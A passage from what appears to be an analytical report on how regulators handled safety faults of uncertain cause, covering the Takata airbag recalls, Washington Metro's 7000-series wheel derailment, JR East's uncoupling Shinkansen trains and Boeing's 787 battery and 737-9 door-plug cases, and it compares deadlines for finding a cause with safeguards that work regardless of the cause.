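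The finding was unusually useful because NHTSA knew which cars had the inflators and could estimate from a car's age and home state how soon its inflators would become dangerous. Keystone's operators, by contrast, knew what kind of weld had failed but not where the other bad welds were.

Replacing the inflators was slower. The Senate staff reported that in March 2016, carmakers' completion rates for the existing recalls ranged from 0.04% to 39.5%. Because parts were scarce, carmakers had installed at least 2.1 million replacements of the same type, without a drying agent. These were safer than the old inflators because the damage takes years to develop, but the amended order required carmakers to replace them all again. By January 2021, carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the about 67 million inflators under recall (NHTSA, 2021).

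### What happened at the second date

The amendment settled the question of inflators without a drying agent before the first deadline arrived. Takata still had until 31 December 2019 to show that inflators with a drying agent were safe. No one had reported a rupture caused by aging propellant in these inflators, but they were also newer.

Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, after agreeing to plead guilty to criminal wrongdoing. Prosecutors had also charged three former executives with falsifying test results. The threat of a recall puts little pressure on a bankrupt company, but the carmakers would have had to replace the airbags, so they had a strong reason to continue the testing. Their coalition had Orbital ATK simulate 30 years of ageing. The tests covered five types of inflator in five vehicles across three temperature zones, and in most cases predicted no failures for at least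 25 years, according to MarketBeat (2020). Limited tests showed that inflators could fail after 14 to 23 years in the extreme heat of South Florida.

NHTSA announced its decision on 7 May 2020, four months after the deadline. It required Volkswagen to recall about 370,000 cars whose inflators could become a risk in as little as four years, according to ABC News' *US won't seek recall of millions of Takata air bag inflators*. The agency judged that the other inflators posed no risk "in the coming years" and left them in place. Press estimates of their number ranged from 40 million to 56 million, but NHTSA later put the total at about 30 million.

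NHTSA reopened the question in September 2021. Its *Desiccated Air Bag Inflator Rupture* (2021) explains that a drying agent can hold only so much water and may be full within five years in the worst climates. After that, the older of Takata's two propellant formulas could degrade just as it had in inflators without a drying agent. NHTSA still saw no present danger but wanted more evidence about the future risk.

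Some of that evidence arrived in November 2026, when Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles worldwide, about 1.12 million of them in the United States. None of the inflators had ruptured. According to bdnews24's *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk* (2026), NHTSA said that monitoring and computer models had found early signs of degradation, and that other carmakers were still testing their inflators. So nearly seven years after the second date, it is still partly unclear how long these inflators remain safe.

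The coalition's forecast looks reasonable for the Hondas. Honda's recall covers cars from 2012 and 2013 in hot regions, and the oldest are now about 14 years old. Toyota's recall fits the forecast less well, because it includes 4Runners from 2016 and 2017. It also includes Corollas from 2003 to 2008, whose inflators are probably replacements from an earlier Takata recall.

### Recalling parts that may be sound

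Takata accepted the 2016 expansion but objected to it. In a statement carried by AftermarketNews, the company said it knew of no ruptures, on the road or in testing, among the tens of millions of inflators that the new recalls would cover. It also said it knew of no new data or analysis that suggested a substantial risk.

The absence of ruptures was weaker evidence than it sounds. The earlier recalls already covered the models known to have ruptured, and many of the remaining inflators were younger or in cooler places. They would not have ruptured by 2016 even if they were going to fail in 2026. Takata's statement also acknowledged that several independent organisations attributed the ruptures to heat, humidity and temperature swings. That explanation applied to these inflators too.

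The 2016 recall didn't really test the default, because NHTSA had found a cause by then. The 2020 decision was a better test. If the recall had been automatic for any inflator without proof of lifelong safety, carmakers would have had to replace about 30 million more. Recalls since then have covered about 4% of that number in the United States. The rest may need replacing later, but most seem to have been used for six more years without harm.

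An unnecessary recall on that scale would have been expensive. General Motors put the cost of a separate Takata recall of more than 6 million vehicles at $1.2 billion, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020). That is up to $200 per vehicle, and at that rate a recall of 30 million would cost roughly $6 billion. An unnecessary recall could also have made some drivers less safe, because replacing sound inflators in Minnesota could use up parts needed to replace dangerous ones in Florida. Parts were already scarce. In 2015, NHTSA calculated that Takata alone would need at least 27 months to make enough replacements for the recalls then under way, even if it sent its whole output to the United States.

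These are good reasons to let the regulator decide at the deadline instead of making the recall automatic, but that discretion also weakens the reversed burden of proof. NHTSA accepted a safety case built largely on research paid for by the carmakers, who stood to save billions if it succeeded. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *Statement on NHTSA's Decision not to Recall Dessicated Takata Airbags* (2020) that the agency had not published the safety data when it received them. A published standard, such as a maximum predicted failure rate at a given age, would have let outsiders check whether the inflators met it.

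## Railways: Washington Metro's wheels and JR East's uncoupled trains

A railway regulator can take a suspect fleet out of service overnight, whereas suspect Takata airbags stayed in cars for years because carmakers could not replace them quickly. In October 2021 the safety commission for Washington's Metro withdrew 748 railcars after wheels moved outwards on an axle and a train derailed. The cars returned for good about eight months later, once Metro could show that it would detect wheel movement before it became dangerous. Nobody could yet fully explain the movement, and engineers went on studying it. When JR East, a Japanese railway company, had an unexplained fault in its high-speed trains in 2025, it stopped running them coupled together for about a week, then resumed with a mechanical lock.

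### Thirty-one wheelsets

A wheelset is an axle with a wheel at each end. The factory presses each wheel onto an axle a few thousandths of an inch wider than the wheel's hole, and friction holds the wheel in place. If this difference in size, called the interference, is too small, a wheel can creep outwards as the axle flexes under load.

Before its Kawasaki-built 7000-series cars carried any passengers, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, knew that wheels could move too far apart. In March 2014, trackside equipment flagged some of its older cars, and inspectors found more than 30 with this problem. Consultants recommended a tighter fit in 2015. By then the factory had assembled many wheelsets for the new cars, and WMATA did not change the 7000-series specification until June 2017. It put 493 cars into service with the looser fit and 255 with the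 tighter one.

Metro's mechanics measured the wheels every 90 days. They found four 7000-series wheelsets outside the limit in 2017, one in 2018, four in 2019, four in 2020 and 18 in 2021 up to the day of the derailment, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Derailment of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train Near Rosslyn Station* (2023).

Metro's railcar engineering and maintenance office knew about these cases, as did Kawasaki, which replaced the wheelsets under warranty. Other Metro departments, senior management and the regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), did not. The commission says its staff had met Metro's railcar staff frequently since July 2020 and had asked both specific and open-ended questions (WMSC, 2024). Metro also did not share its study of the older cars with Kawasaki until after the derailment, and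 it never answered Kawasaki's question about whether the cars with the looser fit needed changing.

The maintenance office had come to treat the anomaly as normal. It had found 13 cases among about 3,000 wheelsets in four years, and it expected the 90-day inspections to catch any others. The chief mechanical officer told investigators that at first there were "only onesies and twosies". The office did not know why the wheels were moving and did not commission an analysis. The manager in charge of the 7000 series said he learned only after the derailment that the number of cases was rising.

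### Three derailments in one afternoon

On 12 October 2021, a Blue Line train with 187 passengers derailed in a tunnel just south of Rosslyn station. One of its wheelsets had already derailed twice that afternoon, at 3:24 and 4:13, but had returned to the rails within about five seconds each time, and no one noticed. At 4:49 it derailed again and stayed off the rails. The driver and the control room thought a brake was stuck, and the driver dragged the derailed car about 1,200 feet further. The last passengers got out at 7:16. One passenger went to hospital, and the damage was about $690,000.

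The wheels on the derailed axle were about two inches further apart than the limit allowed. Ordinary rails tilt outwards a little under sideways pressure, so a wheelset that is too wide can still run along them. The track at a switch is more rigid, and it forced a wheel up and off the rail. All three derailments happened at switches.

The train had passed its daily visual check that morning, but this fault is hard to see, as the NTSB later warned other railways in its *Passenger Railcar Wheelset Alert*. The car had also passed its last full measurement, 75 days earlier.

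### Two withdrawals

Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia created the commission in 2017, with Congress's approval, to replace a weaker body whose poor oversight had contributed to two fatal accidents. The commission can make Metro adopt and carry out corrective actions.

In the days after the derailment, Metro inspected the 7000-series cars and found more wheels out of position. The commission then discovered that Metro had returned a train to service with wheelsets that had failed Metro's own inspections. Metro declined to withdraw the series, so on 17 October the commission ordered it to remove every 7000-series car, about 60% of its railcars, by 5 a.m. the next day (WMSC, 2021). The order also required a plan to assess the cause and to detect and prevent the fault, and another for the safe return of each car, but it set no deadline for either plan.

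The commission kept the cars out of service because it did not know how common the defect was, and nobody had worked out how often to inspect the wheels to catch it before an accident. Before the cars could run again, Metro had to plan how to look for the cause, but it did not have to find it.

On 14 December the commission said it had no technical objection to Metro's first return plan. Luczak reported in *WMATA 7000-Series Cars Sidelined, Again* that up to 336 cars would come back gradually, with an inspection every seven days, and that Metro would then wait 90 days before releasing more. But about two weeks later the commission found that five of the 40 cars back in operation did not meet the plan's inspection criteria, according to Trains. Metro had already said it would pause the return. On 29 December the commission ordered Metro to keep the whole series out of service.

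Metro now had to explain how it would prevent any car that failed a safety-critical inspection from running and stop staff from using procedures outside the plan, according to WTOP's *Metro safety commission orders 7000 Series cars pulled from service again* (2021). It also had to base the inspection interval on data. The commission rejected versions that lacked supporting data or relied on equipment whose safety Metro had not certified. Metro completed an acceptable plan in May 2022, and the cars began returning in June, according to FOX 5 DC's *NTSB releases final report on 2021 Metro derailment of 7000-series car*. Metro revised the plan twice that autumn and again in 2023. By January 2024 it was measuring the original wheelsets every 30 days.

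### Inspecting for a fault without knowing its cause

Inspection can substitute for a known cause only if the interval between measurements is shorter than the time a wheel takes to move from the first detectable shift to a dangerous one. Nobody knew how long that was. Either the wheels on the derailed car had moved most of the way in the 75 days since their last measurement, or the mechanics had missed an earlier movement. NTSB could not determine which. It did find that the movement tends to speed up, because a wheel that has slipped outwards has less of the axle left to grip. A wheel that has moved slowly for a year may therefore start to move faster.

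The first possibility would mean that the 90-day interval was too long, and the second that the measurements were unreliable. There is evidence for the second, since Metro's mechanics had used gauges to pass some wheelsets that a workshop wheel lathe showed to be outside the limit. Metro changed both the interval and the measurement method, introducing a calibrated digital gauge and formal training for the people using it.

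By November 2022 Metro had measured all 2,992 wheelsets in the series and found about 50 more outside the limit. That was more than its mechanics had found in the previous four and a half years, even though the cars had been out of service for much of the time since the derailment. Many of those wheels had probably moved before the derailment, and the old inspections had missed them.

After the cars returned to service, the new inspections kept finding bad wheelsets, and Metro removed them before they caused a derailment. This is good evidence that the method worked at the rates Metro's wheels were moving, but it could not rule out that a wheel would move faster. The commission reduced that risk by letting Metro lengthen the interval between inspections only when the data supported it.

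The December failure happened because Metro ran cars that did not meet the criteria, not because of the gauge or the measurement interval. Weekly measurements protect passengers only if Metro takes the cars that fail them out of service.

The inspections also had an unplanned benefit. Some 7000-series cars carry sensors that record how the train interacts with the track. Metro had been able to use this data since about 2015 but had done little with it. Under the return plan, it began reviewing the data regularly and found track defects that its other inspections had missed.

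### The cause, 26 months later

The NTSB dated its final report 12 December 2023, 26 months after the derailment, and released it on 4 January 2024. The report concluded that the wheelset's design had allowed the wheels to move outwards until they were too far apart, and that one then left the rail at a switch.

The best evidence came from a study that Metro commissioned from the engineering firm Hatch LTK and received in January 2023. The study checked the wheels that had moved against the factory's records of interference, which measures how tightly a wheel fits its axle. Of all wheels with an interference of 0.0040 inches or less, 6.7% had moved. The rate fell steadily as the fit became tighter, to 0.4% at 0.0056 to 0.0060 inches, and no wheel above that range had moved. Both wheels on the derailed axle had an interference of 0.0044 inches. The true rates are probably higher, because about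 half the records of failed wheelsets did not identify which wheel had moved.

A tighter fit should prevent a recurrence, so the loose fit counts as a root cause. It is less clear why Washington had the problem, since no other American transit system reported it when federal officials asked. Kawasaki had told Metro in January 2021 that other forces within Metro's system were moving the wheels, though the two were then arguing over who should pay for the repairs. The safety commission also pointed to the interaction between the cars and the track. NTSB found no contributing track defect, but track that meets Metro's own standards might still push harder on wheels than track in another city. Metro could tighten the fit without knowing why Washington's trains had the problem.

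NTSB also criticised how Metro had handled the early cases. It concluded that if Metro had analysed the trend, it would have noticed the increase in time to respond more effectively. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the derailment "100% preventable", according to WTOP's *NTSB criticizes ‘ineffective safety culture’ at Metro leading up to 2021 derailment* (2024).

The yearly counts are weaker evidence for this than they appear. They were flat until the end of 2020, so the increase could have shown up only during 2021, and the report does not say in which months the 18 cases occurred. The inspections behind the counts also missed some wheelsets. The earlier history is stronger evidence that Metro could have prevented the derailment. Metro had a recommendation for a tighter fit in 2015, adopted it for later cars in 2017, and left the looser fit on the other 493 cars.

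Metro started replacing the wheelsets on 31 July 2023, more than four months before NTSB finished its report. The new wheelsets have an interference of 0.0065 to 0.0080 inches. Three years later Metro had rebuilt every 7000-series axle, and on 7 August 2026 the commission closed both of its 2021 orders (WMSC, *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders*, 2026). Metro must permanently keep the improved measurements, the training and the regular review of track data as part of its maintenance of the series.

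### The commission's own deadlines

The 2021 orders set no date for finding the cause, but the commission has standing deadlines for investigations that Metro conducts itself. *Program Standard Rev. 8* (WMSC, 2025) lists the current ones. The commission's 2024 account of the derailment gives the 30-day limit for proposing a corrective action plan, and a 2024 WMSC letter gives the limit for closing one.

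| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Metro's preliminary report, with a preliminary probable cause | 14 days after the event |
| Metro's draft final report, with the probable cause | 60 days after the event |
| The commission's comments on the draft | 30 days |
| Metro's revised draft | 14 days |
| Metro's proposed corrective action plan | 30 days after the commission orders one |
| The commission's answer to a request to close a plan | 60 days |

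The commission keeps commenting and Metro keeps revising until the commission's staff are satisfied. Metro has to give some answer by day 60, but the commission can keep the investigation open as long as the answer is poor. The commission can also require Metro to correct an urgent hazard without waiting for the report.

A corrective action plan must list specific actions, each with an expected completion date, and include a cost estimate and a hazard rating. Metro must assign the plan to a named individual, not just a department, and must meet its dates once the commission approves it. On 17 January 2024, 13 days after NTSB released its report, the commission ordered Metro to propose a plan to deal with the missing trend analysis. The order set 13 minimum requirements, including a list of safety-critical equipment and a person responsible for analysing the data on each item.

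If the 60-day limit had applied to the derailment, Metro's draft would have been due on 11 December 2021. Metro could have identified the loose fit by then, since its consultants had done so in 2015, but it did not yet have the study showing how tight the fit needed to be. It might well have proposed the 2017 specification for the whole series, and at least two wheels assembled to that specification later turned out to have moved too.

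### Two trains that came apart

JR East runs some of its high-speed trains as coupled pairs, which separate on the way and continue to different cities. On 19 September 2024 one pair came apart between Furukawa and Sendai at 315 km/h, according to *To close in on the causes and background of the Shinkansen coupling* (Watanuki, 2026), a paper from one of the company's unions. The brakes came on automatically and nobody was hurt. JR East found a metal fragment at the terminals of a switch that staff use to separate trains that have not coupled properly. It concluded that the fragment had triggered the uncoupling, and disconnected the switch's wiring as a stopgap.

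On 6 March 2025 another pair of trains separated at about 60 km/h between Ueno and Omiya, in Tokyo's northern suburbs. Again nobody was hurt. The first explanation now looked doubtful, or at least incomplete, because the stopgap should have prevented another separation of the same kind.

The transport ministry, MLIT, acted the same day. It instructed JR East and JR Hokkaido, which owned the cars, to investigate the cause, examine whether the earlier stopgap had worked, and prevent another separation. Including the stopgap was a good decision because it made the companies check the first explanation as well as look for a second. The government's account of the instruction gives no due date.

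JR East suspended coupled running and later extended the suspension to 14 March, according to The Star's *Service suspension for coupled Japan shinkansen trains extended* (2025). On 11 March it still did not know the cause. Its engineers had seen the coupler on one of the trains repeatedly make its uncoupling movement, and they suspected an electrical fault. They decided to fit a device that holds the mechanism in place, so the coupler cannot open even if it receives a false signal. JR East's *東北新幹線上野～大宮間はやぶさ・こまち21号が走行中に連結部が外れ停車した事象の現在の調査状況と当面の対策について* (2025) describes the device as a measure to use until the company finds the cause.

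Nearly nine months after the second separation, JR East published its conclusions, which outside experts had reviewed, in *Our Response to the Incidents in Which Tohoku Shinkansen Trains Came to a Halt* (2025). It now estimated that a faulty control unit had sent a false signal to a valve, causing the valve to open the coupler. The unit sits in a panel that controls coupling and uncoupling. After the first separation, engineers removed that panel, tested it, found nothing wrong and stored it as a spare. JR East later installed the same panel in the train that came apart in March.

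The panel was probably already faulty in September, since it would be quite a coincidence if it had worked properly then and failed on another train in March. The metal fragment may have had little to do with the first separation. The test probably missed the fault because the fault was intermittent, much as Metro's gauges had passed wheels that were out of position. Metro at least remeasured its wheels every 90 days, while JR East seems to have put the panel back into service after a single good result.

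JR East calls its explanation an estimate. In February 2026 the Japan Transport Safety Board said it could not finish its own investigation within a year of the second separation and needed more time to analyse the cause.

### A withdrawn fleet and a locked coupler

JR East could return its coupled trains to service much faster than Metro could return its own trains, because JR East's engineers knew the last movement before the trains separated. They could block that movement whether the false signal came from a switch, a control unit or something else. Metro had no device that could hold a loose wheel in place. The nearest equivalent was the tighter wheel fit, which took three years to install.

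The September stopgap failed because disconnecting the switch could help only if JR East was right that the switch was the source of the signal. The mechanical lock would probably have prevented the March separation even if the company had kept blaming the metal fragment. When a company has a plausible explanation but little proof, a regulator should prefer a safeguard that still works if the explanation is wrong.

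A lock also costs a company less than a withdrawal, which affects how hard it looks for the cause. Metro was missing more than half its railcars, so it had a strong reason to solve the problem quickly. It had an equally strong reason to return cars to service too early, and it did so twice in three months. JR East's trains were running again, so it had less reason to hurry or cut corners. A deadline for the explanation would have been more useful in Japan than in Washington, where the cost of the idle cars already gave Metro a reason to find the cause and the regulator mostly had to make sure the answer was good enough.

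## Boeing: a battery fault never fully explained, and a 90-day plan for factory quality

JR East's mechanical lock kept its trains coupled regardless of what was sending the false signal. In April 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, accepted a similar safeguard for a whole type of aircraft. Batteries on two Boeing 787s had overheated within nine days of each other, and nobody knew why. The FAA let the 787 fly again with a redesigned battery in a steel enclosure. In 2024 it faced a problem that a physical safeguard couldn't solve, poor quality control in Boeing's factories, and gave the company 90 days to write a plan to fix it.

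### Two batteries in nine days

The 787 carries two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. The main battery powers selected electrical equipment, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail. Each battery has eight cells. If a cell gets hot enough, reactions inside it produce heat faster than the heat can escape, and its temperature keeps rising, a process engineers call thermal runaway.

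On 7 January 2013, cleaners smelled smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston airport. The passengers and crew had already left. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and found two small flames at the front of the auxiliary power unit's battery. The aircraft had been delivered less than three weeks earlier and had flown 169 hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Firefighters took about 80 minutes to remove the battery, and one of them suffered a minor burn.

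On 16 January, an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet on its way to Tokyo when the pilots saw a battery warning and noticed an unusual smell. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later and evacuated the aircraft by slide. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) records minor injuries to four of the 137 people on board. The main battery was wrecked but had not caught fire.

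The FAA grounded the 787 that day. Its emergency directive required operators to modify the battery system before the next flight, or take other action the agency approved. Japan's two airlines had already stopped flying the aircraft, and Japan's regulator issued a matching directive the next day. The FAA's directive applied to only six aircraft, all belonging to United Airlines, but other countries' regulators grounded theirs too. The FAA's directive set no deadline and did not require anyone to find the cause.

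### A failure rate that was wrong

When Boeing certified the 787, it estimated that a battery cell would vent, or burst open and release hot gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries had done so within 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the expected number of failures in that time would have been 0.0052. The chance of two or more would have been about 0.0052² / 2, or 1 in 74,000, so it was far more likely that the estimate was wrong.

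The figure came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It inferred a failure rate from about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed. The NTSB found no documented analysis of whether an aircraft would put the cells under more stress.

Boeing had also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would affect only that cell. That assumption relied heavily on a single test in November 2006, when GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell. The cell smoked, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. But GS Yuasa used a preproduction battery, tested it below its maximum operating temperature, and did not electrically ground its case, which would be grounded on the aircraft.

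The missing ground wire affected whether the runaway spread. When the Japanese board later ran nail tests on three batteries, the runaway spread to other cells in both grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one. However, the NTSB got the runaway to spread in an ungrounded battery at the maximum operating temperature.

In early 2013 nobody could explain the short circuit, so nobody could calculate a reliable failure rate for it. The FAA therefore could not simply ask Boeing for a new rate and check that it was low enough. Boeing needed a safety argument that would hold even if cells kept failing.

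### How Boeing made the case for flying again

Boeing first listed everything that might have caused the short circuits. At a congressional hearing in June, the committee chairman said that the company had narrowed the causes to four or five basic possibilities (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *Lessons Learned From the Boeing 787 Incidents*, 2013). The detailed list must have been much longer, because at a briefing in Tokyo in March, the 787's chief engineer, Mike Sinnett, said that the aircraft could still land if there was "an 81st or an 82nd issue" (Leeham News, *Boeing's webcast from Japan on 787 battery fix*). He also said that Boeing might never find the root cause.

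Boeing then changed the battery and its surroundings in three layers, which the FAA set out in its directive of April 2013:

| Layer | Main changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cell less likely to fail | Electrical insulation around each cell; locking nuts on the terminals; better drainage; a narrower voltage range; tighter factory tests | The real cause being on the list |
| Stop a failing cell from setting off the others | More insulation between cells; heat-resistant sleeves on the wiring; vents in the battery case | How much heat a failing cell gives off, and where it goes |
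| Protect the aircraft if the whole battery fails | A sealed stainless steel enclosure, with a titanium duct to the outside | The most heat, pressure and gas the battery can release |

Each change in the first layer targets a possible cause. Drainage might help if damp had caused the short circuits, and a narrower voltage range might help if charging had strained the cells. None of these changes would help much against a cause that Boeing had not thought of.

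The enclosure should work whatever causes the battery to fail. When the pressure inside rises, a thin metal disc bursts and lets the hot gas out through the duct. Sinnett said the enclosure also holds too little oxygen to sustain a fire. Engineers can test the enclosure without knowing why cells fail on aircraft, because they can make a cell fail deliberately. Boeing's tests after the incidents included venting a full battery inside the enclosure with the duct attached.

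The FAA approved Boeing's test plan on 12 March and the modifications on 19 April. The new directive took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding. Ethiopian Airlines flew a 787 the next day, as AIN (2014) reported. The fix was cheap compared with leaving the aircraft idle. The FAA estimated that United would pay $2.8 million to refit its six aircraft, according to DW's *FAA clears Dreamliner fix* (2013).

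Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the June hearing that the agency requires manufacturers to assume a failure and design the aircraft to land safely anyway. She argued that the system had worked this way at Takamatsu, where one layer failed and the others held. The aircraft did land safely, but her account is too kind to the original design, because Boeing had wrongly concluded, largely from the 2006 nail test, that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, and the FAA had not caught the mistake.

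### What the investigators could and could not find

The Japanese board reported in September 2014, 20 months after the incidents, and the NTSB reported in November, after 22 months. Both concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had probably started the failure, but neither could determine what had caused the short circuit.

The NTSB ruled out overcharging and an external short circuit based on flight recorder data, and it found no outside source of heat around the battery. But the runaway had melted much of the evidence, and investigators could not even determine which cell in the Boston battery had failed first. The pattern of heat damage pointed to cell 6, while the recorded voltage looked more like a failure in cell 5.

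They did find several things that could cause a short circuit:

- GS Yuasa wound the cells' electrode sheets into a cylinder and then flattened them, which could leave wrinkles where lithium metal builds up.
- Welding near open cells could scatter tiny metal particles into them, and the scanner GS Yuasa used to check finished cells was not sharp enough to show small ones.
- In simulated APU starts, a riveted joint in one cell reached 315°F without the battery's monitoring system detecting it. Boeing had set the maximum operating temperature at 158°F, but the cells began to heat themselves at 144°F.
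- Cold may have contributed, because it encourages lithium metal to form inside a cell. The Japanese board noted that all the failures had happened in January.

Any of these, alone or together, might have caused the failures. The investigators showed that each was possible but could not connect any of them to the cells that failed.

They had more success explaining how the failure spread. The Japanese board thinks it very likely that cell 6 of the Takamatsu battery swelled, melted its insulation and touched a metal brace. Current then flowed through the battery box and its ground wire, causing electrical arcs that helped destroy the other cells. This explains why the 2006 test, which had no ground wire, was so reassuring.

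Whether anyone found the root cause therefore depends on which incident the FAA wanted to prevent. Nobody knows what would have to change to stop a cell from short-circuiting, but to stop one failed cell from filling an aircraft with smoke, Boeing had to keep the heat from spreading and contain the gas. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB cited both the short circuit and Boeing's failure to design against its worst effects, and it blamed the FAA for missing that failure during certification.

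If the FAA had ordered Boeing to find the cause of the short circuit within 90 days and kept the 787 grounded until it did, the grounding would have lasted until at least the end of 2014. Boeing might also have been tempted to pick the most plausible cause on its list and declare the matter solved, much as Takata kept finding new factory mistakes to blame.

### Narita, January 2014

The redesigned battery had its first real test less than nine months after the 787 returned to service. On 14 January 2014, a maintenance technician in the cockpit of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita saw white smoke rising from under the fuselage. One cell of the main battery had overheated and burst.

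The other seven cells still worked. The neighbouring cell had some heat damage, but the equipment bay outside the enclosure was clean. Brown residue near the vent under the aircraft showed that material had gone out through the duct. The battery still gave 27 volts, down from about 31, a drop roughly equal to the voltage of one cell. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) concluded that this would have been enough for continued flight, and that the second and third layers had worked as intended.

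The result best supports the second layer. In 2013 the runaway damaged all eight cells in each of the two batteries, but this time it stopped at one cell. This was a weaker test of the enclosure, which had to handle gas from one cell instead of eight. For the worst case, the FAA still had to rely on Boeing's laboratory tests.

The first layer had failed, at least for this cell, though it may still have made failures rarer. The Japanese board counted three failures in under 250,000 flight hours. Two came in the first 52,000 hours, before the redesign, and one in the roughly 200,000 hours after it. But if the redesign had made no difference, there would be about an 11% chance of at least two of the three failures falling in the first 52,000 hours. The overall failure rate was at least 120 times Boeing's original estimate.

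Investigators had much better evidence this time, because only one cell had burned. They took apart four of the surviving cells in sealed boxes filled with dry, unreactive gas. They found wrinkles, a speck that may have been lithium metal, and particles of steel, copper and aluminium. But the cells are made with the same metals, so the particles may have come from the dismantling. The battery also contained water droplets, but these may have condensed only after the failure. After 11 months, the bureau had no conclusive evidence for any cause.

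The bureau nevertheless asked Boeing to keep examining the possible causes and to speed up further design improvements, but it set no deadline. It had already found the aircraft safe and made the request to reassure passengers and the public. The Japanese board likewise recommended that the FAA make Boeing continue to study the short circuits. These requests were sensible, but Boeing, like JR East, was no longer under much pressure to hurry.

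### When a regulator can do without the cause

The FAA's decision was defensible because a failing battery can harm an aircraft in only a few ways. It can release heat, pressure, smoke and flammable liquid, and it can stop supplying power. The battery also stays in one place and holds a limited amount of energy, so engineers can build a container strong enough for the worst case. It is much less clear that an AI agent's failures can be bounded in this way.

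The list of effects has to be complete, though. The enclosure deals with fire and smoke but not the loss of power. The Japanese board found that when a cell vented, a switch inside the battery, called a contactor, could open unexpectedly and disconnect the battery. The board asked the FAA to assess the effects in flight, including the risk of losing all electrical power.

The safeguard also has to be testable without knowing the cause. Boeing could force a cell to fail and measure what escaped. But the 2006 nail test had used the same basic method and produced the wrong result, because the test battery was not set up as it would be on an aircraft. Such tests need to be run more than once, with the battery installed as it would be on the aircraft and under the worst conditions it might face. The NTSB recommended similar tests in May 2014 and judged that Boeing's tests of the redesigned battery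 had been consistent with its advice.

Like Keystone's pressure cut, the grounding protected people during the work and gave the company a reason to finish it, but it did both more completely.

None of this dealt with how the cells were made. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the power system, and Thales had hired GS Yuasa. Thales audited the battery factory in 2011 and 2012 but did not raise the wrinkles or the metal particles. Neither Boeing nor the FAA audited it before the Boston fire. In March 2014, the FAA and Boeing concluded in a joint review that the 787 was soundly designed, but recommended that Boeing make sure suppliers understood their responsibilities. Eight months later, the NTSB told Boeing and the FAA to supervise suppliers more effectively.

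### A missing set of bolts and a 90-day plan

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. The NTSB soon found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so others could repair rivets, and no one had recorded the job.

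The FAA dealt with the immediate danger easily, by grounding the 737-9s that had the plug until airlines had inspected them. But if workers could remove safety-critical bolts without leaving a record, they could make other mistakes, and nobody could list in advance which parts of which aircraft would be affected. Boeing therefore could not contain the problem with an enclosure, as it had with the battery.

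The FAA limited production instead. In January 2024 it said that it would not let Boeing expand production of the 737 MAX, the family that includes the 737-9, which held the company to 38 aircraft a month. On 28 February it gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for its systemic quality problems. Boeing's leaders went through the plan with the agency on 30 May. It proposed changes to training, work instructions, supplier oversight and the way employees report problems, and it included six measures of whether production was under control:

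- the share of employees whom Boeing judged proficient
- hours spent correcting defects in parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts from suppliers
- hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft left the factory
- quality defects found on each aircraft before delivery

The FAA kept Boeing's limit at 38 planes a month for more than 16 months after it received the plan. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. So the FAA set a deadline only for the plan, which Boeing could certainly produce in 90 days, and tied the production limit to the improvement itself, which nobody could schedule.

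The production limit had a weaker link to safety than the battery enclosure did, because an aircraft built at the slower rate can still leave the factory without its bolts. The argument for a limit is that a factory already struggling with missing parts and unfinished work will make more mistakes if it speeds up. That is plausible, but no laboratory test could have confirmed it.

### The root cause of a habit

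In its final account of the door plug in June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for not giving factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its procedure for removing parts. This finding is more specific than a complaint about safety culture, and Boeing can act on it. Someone could still ask why the training was poor, and then why managers had tolerated that, but each answer would be further removed from the bolts and harder to test.

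When a physical part fails, investigators can often change one thing and see whether the failure stops. Metro, for example, could compare loose wheels with tight ones. Boeing can't run the same factory with and without better training, and it changed many things at once. If defects fall, nobody will know for certain which change was responsible, and another serious defect wouldn't prove that the plan was useless.

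So it may be better to ask a company what it will change, and how outsiders can tell whether it has, than to ask for a single cause of its habits. Boeing's measures are reasonably good for this purpose. Rework and unfinished jobs are closely related to the door plug failure, because workers had opened the plug to allow a late repair. Proficiency is a weaker measure, since Boeing decides who counts as proficient.

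A company can also improve some of these numbers by recording fewer problems. GS Yuasa's battery factory rejected less than 1% of its cells, but the NTSB concluded that its inspections were probably missing defects. A falling defect count at Boeing could also mean that inspections are missing defects, unless FAA inspectors look at the aircraft themselves.

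## Davis-Besse: a first root-cause report that was not enough

Poor inspections missed a much more dangerous defect at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Staff saw signs of a leak for years without finding it, while acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor. After a repair crew discovered the hole in March 2002, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, kept the plant shut for two years. The owner, FirstEnergy, explained the corrosion in about five weeks but took much longer to explain why nobody had noticed it.

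### A standing duty to find the cause

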